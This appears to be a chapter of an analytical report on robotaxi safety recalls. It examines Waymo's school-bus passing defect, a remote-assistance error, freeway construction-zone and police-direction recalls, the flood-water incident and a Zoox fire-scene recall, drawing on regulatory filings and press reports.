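Waymo filed recall 25E084 in December 2025 because its cars had slowed or stopped for school buses and then driven past them while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Like Zoox's unnecessary lane crossings, this broke traffic rules without causing a crash. The recall covers 3,067 driving systems. Waymo traced the problem to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses. The feature began to malfunction when a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.

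American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the driver's side. In Texas, where most of the known incidents happened, drivers approaching a bus that shows these signals must stop and stay stopped, even if they see no child, because the bus may hide one who is about to cross.

### A courtesy rule and a new prediction

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software has features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car that determined it was in the way of such a vehicle would move on. This is reasonable when a robotaxi has stopped in front of a city bus on a narrow street, and Waymo reports no trouble with school buses from these features before the autumn of 2025.

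The driverless software release of 20 August 2025 changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be impeding the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

Waymo does not disclose what the software predicted about the buses. It may have predicted that the bus would move off and treated the Waymo car as the obstacle in its way. A bus stands still both when it is letting children off and when something is blocking it. The red lights and stop arm distinguish the two cases, but it is unclear from the filing whether the new prediction method used them.

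On Waymo's account, the behaviour depended on the combination of rule and prediction:

| Software | Does the car judge that it is blocking the bus? | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | No | Waits |
| August release | Sometimes, wrongly | Drives past |
| After the November fix | Possibly still | Waits, because the bus's signals take precedence |

The last row follows from the remedy. Waymo says the car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. This changes the rule, but Waymo does not mention correcting the prediction. Changing the rule is probably the more reliable fix, because the car should wait even if a later release reintroduces the same misjudgement.

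Judging by the remedy, the old rule evidently had no exception for a school bus with flashing lights, and it didn't need one as long as the software never classified such a bus as blocked. Engineers testing the rule with the old predictions would have seen cars wait correctly, and separate tests of the new predictions might even have shown better accuracy on average. To find the error, engineers would have had to run the rule and the new predictions together in an encounter with a school bus and check whether the car stayed put. A software update introduced the flaw, as in Cruise's bus crash.

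Waymo points out that nobody was hit and that the sensors and software for detecting people "remained fully functional" while its cars drove past. But detection can come too late to prevent a collision, and staying stopped removes the danger without requiring the car to detect anyone. Suppose a car passes a bus at 25 mph and a child steps out from in front of the bus, 6 metres ahead of the car. Even if the car detects the child instantly and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it hits the child at about 16 mph. A separate collision-avoidance system would have the same difficulty, since it would not brake until the child appeared.

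### Eight weeks from the first known event to the fix

The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known result of the defect.

In October, engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in how often Waymo cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent software change, rather than wait for the next regular release. The hotfix reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo does not describe the other improvements to behaviour around school buses that came with it.

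NHTSA had meanwhile opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September, that the agency learned of from the media. A Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm.

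The Atlanta event may be the one in Waymo's chronology. The dates match, but NHTSA describes a car that first stopped, while Waymo describes one that slowed to 5 mph, and Waymo does not name a city. If they are separate events, it is unclear whether Waymo attributes the Atlanta one to the defect that led to the recall.

On 24 November, a week after the last car had the hotfix, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking Waymo by email whether it had an appropriate fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. The order of events suggests that Waymo repaired the software on its own initiative but needed some prompting to call the repair a recall.

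### Why Waymo counted 12 and Austin 19

Waymo links 12 citations to the defect, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) adds six cases reported by Atlanta's schools.

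| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (Waymo) | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo links to the recalled defect |
| 19 (Austin) | Late August to 20 November 2025 | Violations recorded by the district |
| 6 (Atlanta) | May to 11 November 2025 | Cases reported by the city's schools |

Part of the difference comes from the dates. At 1.5 a week, 19 violations take almost 13 weeks, so the Austin count must start in late August. That agrees with FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, which dates the count from the first week of classes. Most Waymo cars did not receive the new release until mid-September, and the Atlanta count begins three months before the release existed. Any violations from before the release must have had another cause. Waymo's chronology also hints at earlier violations, since an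 "increased" rate of passing implies that engineers had an earlier rate to compare it with.

Waymo also defines the defect narrowly, as a car that stops or is stopping for a bus and then proceeds too early. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, says that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that the cars in the district's videos slowed or stopped first "in some cases". The courtesy rule would not explain a car that never reacts, which may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals.

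A violation does not always lead to a citation, and Waymo's event of 22 September did not lead to one. In Austin, cameras on the buses record passing vehicles, and a contractor called BusPatrol reviews the footage and forwards likely offences to the district's police. If the police agree, they send a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo does not say where its 12 citations came from, so some may be from Atlanta or elsewhere. Subtracting 12 from 19 therefore does not show that seven Austin cases had other causes.

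The cameras probably also partly explain why Austin is so prominent. The district has them on all 519 of its buses, while a district without cameras would learn that a robotaxi had passed a stopped bus only if someone reported it. NHTSA opened its investigation after a single event, but it noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

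### Better than human drivers?

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. Human drivers in Austin often pass the buses illegally. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, says the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to passing vehicles, 24 of them to Waymo by mid-January.

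Waymo cars therefore committed about one in 290 of the violations, assuming that both figures cover the same period. They did better than the average vehicle over those months if they accounted for more than one in 290 encounters with stopped buses, and worse if they accounted for fewer. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but the public figures on violations don't include that number.

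Pickford instead compares Waymo with the people who received a violation in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second one. This is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But Cruise had presented robotaxis as having an advantage because one correction reaches every car. By that standard, the violations should have stopped, or nearly stopped, once the whole fleet had an effective fix.

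### Violations after the update

The district says that in a letter of 5 November, Waymo assured it that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The car then went through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped, according to an extract from the district's letter in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025).

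Waymo only began installing the hotfix on 5 November, and some cars ran the old software for up to 12 more days, so these five violations do not prove that the hotfix failed. But if the district describes the letter correctly, Waymo's assurance was premature.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The pause would have cost Waymo a good deal of business, since those hours include both rush hours, but it would have protected students whatever the cause of the violations.

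In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they tested for four hours. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, when every car should have had the hotfix for weeks. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes the 19 December case, in which a car appears to slow down without stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. By then, the local broadcaster KXAN had counted at least 22 cases in Austin, and children were visible in seven of the videos.

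Waymo described the December test as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", which points to perception. If Waymo was studying how its cars detect the lights on different buses, it may have suspected that the cars sometimes missed or misread the signals. The recall filing instead attributes the problem to prediction and the courtesy rule. The hotfix gives red lights precedence over courtesy, which does not help a car that has not recognised the red lights. Such a perception error would explain how cars could still pass buses even if the hotfix worked as described, but Waymo has not publicly attributed any of the later violations to one.

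Waymo also said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, and the Austin figures are compatible with that. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. It recorded five more by mid-January, or roughly 0.6 a week, over a period that included the winter holidays. The size of any improvement is uncertain because the numbers are small and the amount of driving Waymo did around Austin's buses may have changed.

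### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. It opened investigation HWY26FH007 on 23 January 2026, after Austin had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The district's count was 24 about a week earlier, and neither source explains the discrepancy. The preliminary findings, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), focus on the 12 January event.

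At about 7:55 that morning, a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The weather was clear and it was daylight. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed it on the right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

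Until the agent replied, the software had done better than the human drivers around it. It had stopped the car, as the law requires, and requested remote assistance because it was uncertain. Remote assistance is meant to be the fallback in such cases, but here the agent's reply led the car to pass the stopped bus.

The NTSB does not report what the agent could see, for how long, or from which cameras. Four cars had driven past the bus before the agent answered. If the agent saw them on the video, the moving traffic could have suggested that the signals were off, but this is a guess.

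Waymo described how such requests work in a filing with California's utilities regulator about a power cut in San Francisco. At a junction with dark traffic lights, a car may ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, the number of requests slowed response times. Waiting is cautious, but it makes the answer important.

The higher a car's initial estimate that a bus's signals are on, the less weight it should give to an agent's "No". Suppose that Waymo cars stop and send agents this question 1,000 times, and that the bus's signals are on in 900 of those cases. If agents answer correctly 95% of the time, they will wrongly answer "No" in 45 of the 900 cases and rightly answer "No" in 95 of the other 100. Of the 140 cars that receive a "No", 45, or almost one in three, would then pass a bus with its signals on. If agents were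 right 99% of the time, the share would still be about one in 12.

These figures are invented, and the real ones may be much better. They show why one wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the agent was unusually careless. If most of the buses that cars stop for do have their signals on, a noticeable share of approvals will be wrong even when agents are reliable. A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may drive past children instead of waiting until the bus leaves or someone corrects the answer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No", or keep the car stopped while its own cameras show what looks like an extended stop arm.

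The trade magazine School Bus Fleet titled its article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent's answer was wrong, but the investigators may also find fault with the question, the video, the agent's training or a design that lets the car proceed on one answer. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months.

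Almost six weeks before the event, NHTSA had asked Waymo about this weakness in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during an incident.

The event on East Oltorf Street does not match the defect described in the recall. According to the NTSB, the car left because an agent had answered the car's query. There is no sign that its software had determined that it was blocking the bus, so the hotfix may have been working correctly that morning. The NTSB has not published comparable detail on the other Austin incidents it is investigating, which include one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle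 illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports the agency's confirmation that it has added a 25 March incident to its investigation.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), was that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date" of 17 November 2025. NHTSA wants to assess whether the remedy was adequate and identify what caused the later incidents.

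Waymo responded that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

NHTSA's claim shows that Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses more than a few times after the whole fleet had the hotfix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's opening document, reports that NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but keeps the total and the number reported by Waymo confidential. The document publicly lists only eight citations from Austin.

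The confidential reports must matter a great deal, because the public counts suggest that most incidents happened before the remedy date. Austin and Atlanta together had 25 cases by 20 November 2025, nearly all probably from before the remedy date, and press and NTSB accounts identify only about half a dozen later cases in Austin. If most of NHTSA's incidents came after the remedy date, the agency must either know of many later cases that the public does not or have left out many of the early ones.

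Even if most incidents came after the remedy, that also doesn't show whether the weekly rate rose or fell. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, and NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period. If there had been 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the following 45, most would have come after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.3. Changes in the fleet's mileage and school holidays would complicate the comparison.

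It is also unclear how many of the later incidents involve the recalled defect. In its first investigation, NHTSA asked about any case, whatever the cause, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading or unloading, was about to do so, or had its stop arm out. That definition includes the 12 January incident involving the wrong answer, and any incident in which a car failed to detect the lights. Either kind of incident would be evidence that the remedy failed only if the remedy was supposed to keep cars from passing school buses for any reason.

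Waymo's claim also has limits. The incident of 25 March is compatible with it, because "since March" can mean after the end of that month. Schools were closed for much of the summer, so the seven months to early November had considerably fewer school days than the length of the period suggests. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, a reviewer, and a police officer who agrees that there was a violation. Waymo knows from its own monitoring how often its cars pass stopped buses, and found the event of 22 September 2025 that way, so it could have reported the number of these events instead of citations.

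Still, a period without citations is more meaningful in Austin than elsewhere, because every school bus there has cameras and the district was watching for Waymo cars. If the claim is correct, it is fair evidence that the cars had improved by autumn 2026. It does not show that the November 2025 hotfix was responsible, since Waymo may have changed the software, the remote assistance procedure or both in the months between.

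NHTSA therefore has to decide whether the recall was meant to remove a courtesy rule that overrode red lights or to stop Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses. The hotfix may have removed the rule completely, but if the recall was meant to stop the cars from passing buses, the remedy was incomplete for at least four months. A recall query can end with NHTSA seeking a new or expanded recall, and a new one might have to cover the remote assistance procedure as well as the car's software.

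## Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes and at junctions directed by police

In June 2026, Waymo filed recall 26E035 because its cars might drive into freeway roadworks at speed. It wrote that the software failed to recognise the roadworks, ranked other hazards above them, or both. Waymo had also reported wrongly ordered priorities in the school-bus recall six months earlier. Waymo updated the cars and returned to freeways, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. California barred them from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall, 26E086, on 19 November. On the same day it filed 26E087, after a car that had stopped for a police officer moved off when traffic hid the officer from view.

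Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, noted that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets. Waymo had therefore identified both construction and police activity as relevant situations in advance.

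### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. It also calls the construction zones "pre-planned", so Waymo could in principle have kept its cars off those ramps even if they did not recognise the signs.

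Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company made operational changes to improve its awareness of and response to closures. Waymo does not disclose how many cities the restriction covered or when it ended.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove from open freeway lanes into adjacent lanes closed for active construction, passing between the cones that separated them. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. These seven events and the six in Phoenix make at least 13, because Waymo says the committee also considered "other events" but does not describe them.

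Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. He describes warning signs, flashing lights and a confusing merge where lanes were disappearing in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. It is unclear whether his ride was one of the seven.

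Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA (2026) dates Waymo's report to 12 June, within five working days of that decision. The recall covers 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all capable of driverless freeway operation, and software going back to 17 March 2022. Waymo's tow-truck and pole recalls also go back to March 2022, so the date may just mark the start of this generation's driverless software and probably does not show when the freeway flaw arose. Waymo again left the cause field blank.

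### Missing a closed lane and ranking it too low

Waymo attributes the defect to the software "failing to recognize the construction zone" and/or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". For Phoenix, Waymo mentions only the failure to recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it gives both reasons but doesn't say how many of the seven cars each one applies to.

A failure to recognise the zone is most naturally classed as a perception error, though an out-of-date map could contribute. A ranking error arises later, when the planner compares the dangers of different paths. Waymo does not name the other hazards, but they could include a lorry merging into the car's lane, a vehicle braking ahead or debris on the road. When the planner steers the car away from one of these, the closed lane may be the emptiest space nearby.

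Either error, or a mixture of both, could send a car through the cones, as a simple scoring scheme shows. Suppose a lorry is merging ahead and the planner gives staying in the lane a score of 5 points. The score for moving over is the estimated chance that the next lane is closed, multiplied by the penalty for entering a closed lane. The planner picks the option with the lower score.

| Situation | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty for entering a closed lane | Cost of moving over | Choice |
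|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software works well | 90% | 20 points | 18 points | Stay |
| Closure mostly missed | 20% | 20 points | 4 points | Enter |
| Penalty far too low | 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points | Enter |
| Both somewhat too low | 50% | 9 points | 4.5 points | Enter |

In the last row, neither error alone would have made the car leave its lane. The expected penalty for moving over would be 10 points with a 50% estimate and the full penalty, and about 8 points with a 90% estimate and a 9-point penalty. As with the school-bus rule, testing the two parts separately could miss the combination. The numbers are invented, and Waymo may not use a scheme like this.

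It would also be wrong to ban the car from ever entering a closed lane. If the lorry were about to hit the car, staying put might carry a 50-point penalty, and moving into an empty lane behind cones would be better. But that justifies only a brief swerve. The defect Waymo describes includes driving "at speed" inside the zone, where workers and machinery may be just ahead, and a nearby lorry does not explain why a car would keep doing so after the lorry had passed. Either the software still had not recognised that the car was in a closed lane, or it had no adequate response.

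### What Waymo changed in June

The remedy addressed both errors. Waymo says the new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones and at ranking them against other hazards. The car also slows when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Slowing is useful even when the software's output is uncertain. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 20 metres from 35 mph. However, as in Cruise's and Zoox's braking recalls, a false alarm slows the car needlessly in fast traffic.

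Waymo also improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slade's account of a police chase suggests why this was needed. Waymo says it also made operational changes to better identify pre-planned construction zones and keep cars from entering them, and that it has enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that has entered one. It does not explain what the added capability is.

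Remote help of this kind limits the consequences of an error that has already happened, and it has to arrive quickly. Cruise's staff connected about five seconds after the 2023 pedestrian crash. In five seconds, a car travels about 145 metres at 65 mph, or a little under 80 metres if it has slowed to 35 mph, so remote help would work better combined with the speed reduction. Both still depend on a person or system noticing that the car is in the wrong place.

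The recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June contained little about the rollout of the remedy, because Waymo had not finished installing it. According to Waymo's revised report of 2 July, the company began updating cars on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, presumably with cars that already had the new software.

Press accounts put the return to freeways later. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates it to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix, the first city. Waymo may have driven on freeways without paying passengers for the first few weeks, which would explain the difference.

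### Burlingame and the traffic break

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic so that debris could be removed from the road.

In what police call a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind can pass, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The road ahead then empties and people can work on it. No sign or cone marks the closure. Hogan says he was confused the first time he saw a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

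According to Freedom Bunker's description of a widely shared video, a Waymo car sped past stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder. Several officers had to block its path with their cars to keep it back.

Waymo has not published an explanation for this behaviour. The planner may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, which it would normally overtake, or the software may have recognised them as police cars without identifying the traffic break. Waymo's June improvement to how its cars respond to emergency vehicles may not have applied, because it was limited to cases where the car detected a possible construction zone, and a traffic break has none of the usual signs of one.

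Hogan doubts the outcome would have been very bad, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. He still thinks the company was right to stop. The people clearing the road rely on the police to keep it empty, so they have less reason to watch for a car coming at freeway speed.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, barring the company from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state, for passengers or for testing. The restriction became public six days later. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV said Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", citing "recurring incursions" into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment.

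The DMV objected in particular to the repetition. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the Burlingame event happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar ones. The freeway ban has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that before the ban is lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

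The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether in 2023, but Waymo kept its service on California's other streets. New state rules may have made this narrower response easier. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April, and Freedom Bunker writes that they let the agency place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet.

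In response, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips outside California to evaluate its performance. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists the affected markets as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Testing with trained staff behind the wheel continued. Potter counts this as Waymo's second freeway pause of the year, but Waymo's own chronology also includes an April restriction, which would make this the third.

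Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the Route 101 events caused no collisions or injuries. The lack of collisions is relevant but weak evidence. If one in five entries into a closed lane led to a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in the 11 entries Waymo reported for that autumn. Waymo also cites a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure covers all its driverless miles, presumably most of them on city streets, so it does not show how safely the cars handle freeway roadworks.

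Waymo will also find it hard to use staffed test drives alone to prove that it has fixed the problem. If 4,488 cars produce 11 events in 40 days, a test fleet of 100 would produce about one every five months at the same rate per car, so a month without one would be very weak evidence of a fix. Waymo would have to deliberately send its test cars to roadworks and replay past encounters in simulation with small changes.

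### The November recall and the June remedy

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November over cars driving in closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 driving systems of the fifth and sixth generations, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. According to Rivers' account of the recall documents, Waymo reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before California's order. It reports no collisions or injuries. The DMV cites only the events of 5 and 6 November in its public statement, so those on 9 November may have happened in another state, or the agency may not yet have known about them.

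The recall has no permanent remedy yet. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. It also reduced its cars' operating scope in its recall over flooded roads earlier in the year.

Waymo reported events nearly as often in autumn as in spring, with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen, because the fleet was larger in autumn and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The company has not published its freeway mileage for either period, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

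The events also came in clusters. Five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If Waymo counts each Burlingame car separately, another three happened on 5 November, which puts 18 of the 24 events on four days. The most likely reason is that several cars with the same software met the same closure, as two cars had met the same tow truck in Phoenix. Waymo could prevent some of these repeats by closing a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car has entered it wrongly. Staff or another car would have to notice the mistake, though, because a car that has not recognised a closure cannot report it.

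It is not publicly known whether the autumn events had the same cause as those in spring. In June, Waymo said its cars might enter "freeway construction zones" and gave two reasons, which concerned recognition and the ranking of hazards. In November, it described "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Published accounts of the new filing mention neither reason. Closed lanes also include more than construction zones, since police can close a lane after a crash or for debris.

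The Burlingame event is the strongest sign of a common cause. Three cars entered an active construction closure on a Bay Area freeway, much as seven had done in May, so the June remedy did not reliably prevent such entries. But the software could have failed for a new reason, such as recognising the cones but misjudging which side of them was closed. If the closure was planned, Waymo's operational changes should also have kept the cars away, but the company has not said whether the closure was on its list.

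The reported events begin on 1 October, three months after every car had the June software. The remedy may have worked until a later release weakened it, as an August release had disrupted the cars' behaviour around school buses. Or Waymo may have driven little on freeways over the summer, or searched its records only from October. A list of events by date and software version would help distinguish these explanations.

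The traffic break fits the June description worst, because there was no construction zone to recognise or rank. The count of eight events ends on the day of the traffic break, so Waymo may have included it. If so, recall 26E086 probably covers more than one kind of error, and better cone detection would fix only some of them.

### An officer behind passing traffic

Recall 26E087 concerns people directing traffic by hand at junctions, which Waymo calls manual traffic control. It covers 4,488 driving systems and follows a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account of the filing. Officers were directing traffic at a junction, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came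 out from behind a large obstruction.

The car obeyed the officer's signal at first, so its software had recognized it. The software then apparently let the order lapse when the officer disappeared from view. Human drivers know that an order to stop remains in force until the officer waves them on, even if a passing bus blocks their view. Waymo has not disclosed whether the software dropped the officer from its list of objects or kept the officer on the list but no longer applied the order.

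The car also misjudged how much it could see. A large obstruction can hide an approaching vehicle and make a junction look empty. Officers often direct traffic because drivers cannot safely work out the right of way themselves. More caution about hidden areas might have prevented this crash even after the software had lost the officer's order, but a car that waited for a perfect view of every junction would make little progress in a city.

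A car that kept following an officer's order for a few seconds after losing sight of the officer would handle many cases. A 12-metre bus crossing at 10 mph hides a standing officer for a little under three seconds. A line of slow traffic can hide one for much longer, and an officer may leave once the traffic lights work again. A car that kept following an order to stop indefinitely would then block the junction, so engineers need a rule for when an order expires. The car could wait until it sees the officer again, until other vehicles in its lane start moving, or until remote staff confirm that nobody is directing traffic. Waymo has not published the rule it chose.

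Waymo took much longer to install this update than the June 2026 freeway update, which reached the whole fleet in two weeks. It began in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The pace suggests the company treated the update as a routine improvement. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the timing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. In a statement to Engadget, quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo called both November recalls "voluntary" and "standard steps" in its approach to safety.

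Waymo finished the update on the same day that one of its cars tried to get around the traffic break on Interstate 280, so that car may already have had software for following an officer's directions. But Waymo describes the remedy as one for intersections, where an officer usually stands in the road and gives hand signals. In a traffic break, the officer directs traffic by how they drive a patrol car, and a system that recognizes hand signals well could still mistake the patrol car for slow traffic to overtake.

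## Driving into flood water and smoke

When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the company first kept them off freeways rather than changing how they drove. It also responded with restrictions on where its cars could go after a flood in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. An empty car there detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The resulting recall, 26E026, covers 3,791 driving systems. In June, a Zoox robotaxi entered a fire scene hidden by smoke, and Zoox filed recall 26E044 for 105 robotaxis. Zoox also restricted where its cars drove at first, but it had new software on all of them within about a week.

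### A car that slowed and kept going

The San Antonio road had a speed limit of 40 mph. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car away, and recovering it from Salado Creek took days, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026).

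The software detected the flooding and responded to it, but did not refuse to take the road. Waymo defines the defect as a car on a higher-speed road that "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The closest parallel is the utility pole in Phoenix, which Waymo's software evidently detected but did not avoid. Better sensors alone would not have fixed either problem.

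Waymo left the cause field blank and does not explain why the software only slowed the car. The word "potentially" suggests that the software had not determined how deep the water was. Depth is hard to judge because a deep flood can look much like a large puddle, and avoiding every puddle would make the car impractical in the rain. The software could in principle estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water with the height of the road on its three-dimensional map, but Waymo has not disclosed whether it does.

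Slowing is a reasonable compromise for many uncertain hazards, and in shallow water it makes a skid less likely, but it does very little to reduce the danger from deep water. If a car weighs 2,200 kilograms and its underside measures 8 square metres, each centimetre of water above the underside lifts about 80 kilograms. At 14 centimetres, the water takes roughly half the weight off the tyres, and at 28 centimetres the car floats, if none leaks in. A current can push the car off the road well before it floats. Driving at 10 mph instead of 40 changes none of these figures, so slowing mainly gave the software more time in which it could have ordered a stop.

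It is also unclear why the defect is limited to higher-speed roads. Engineers may have made the software less likely to stop where traffic approaches quickly from behind, which would be the same trade-off as in the braking recalls.

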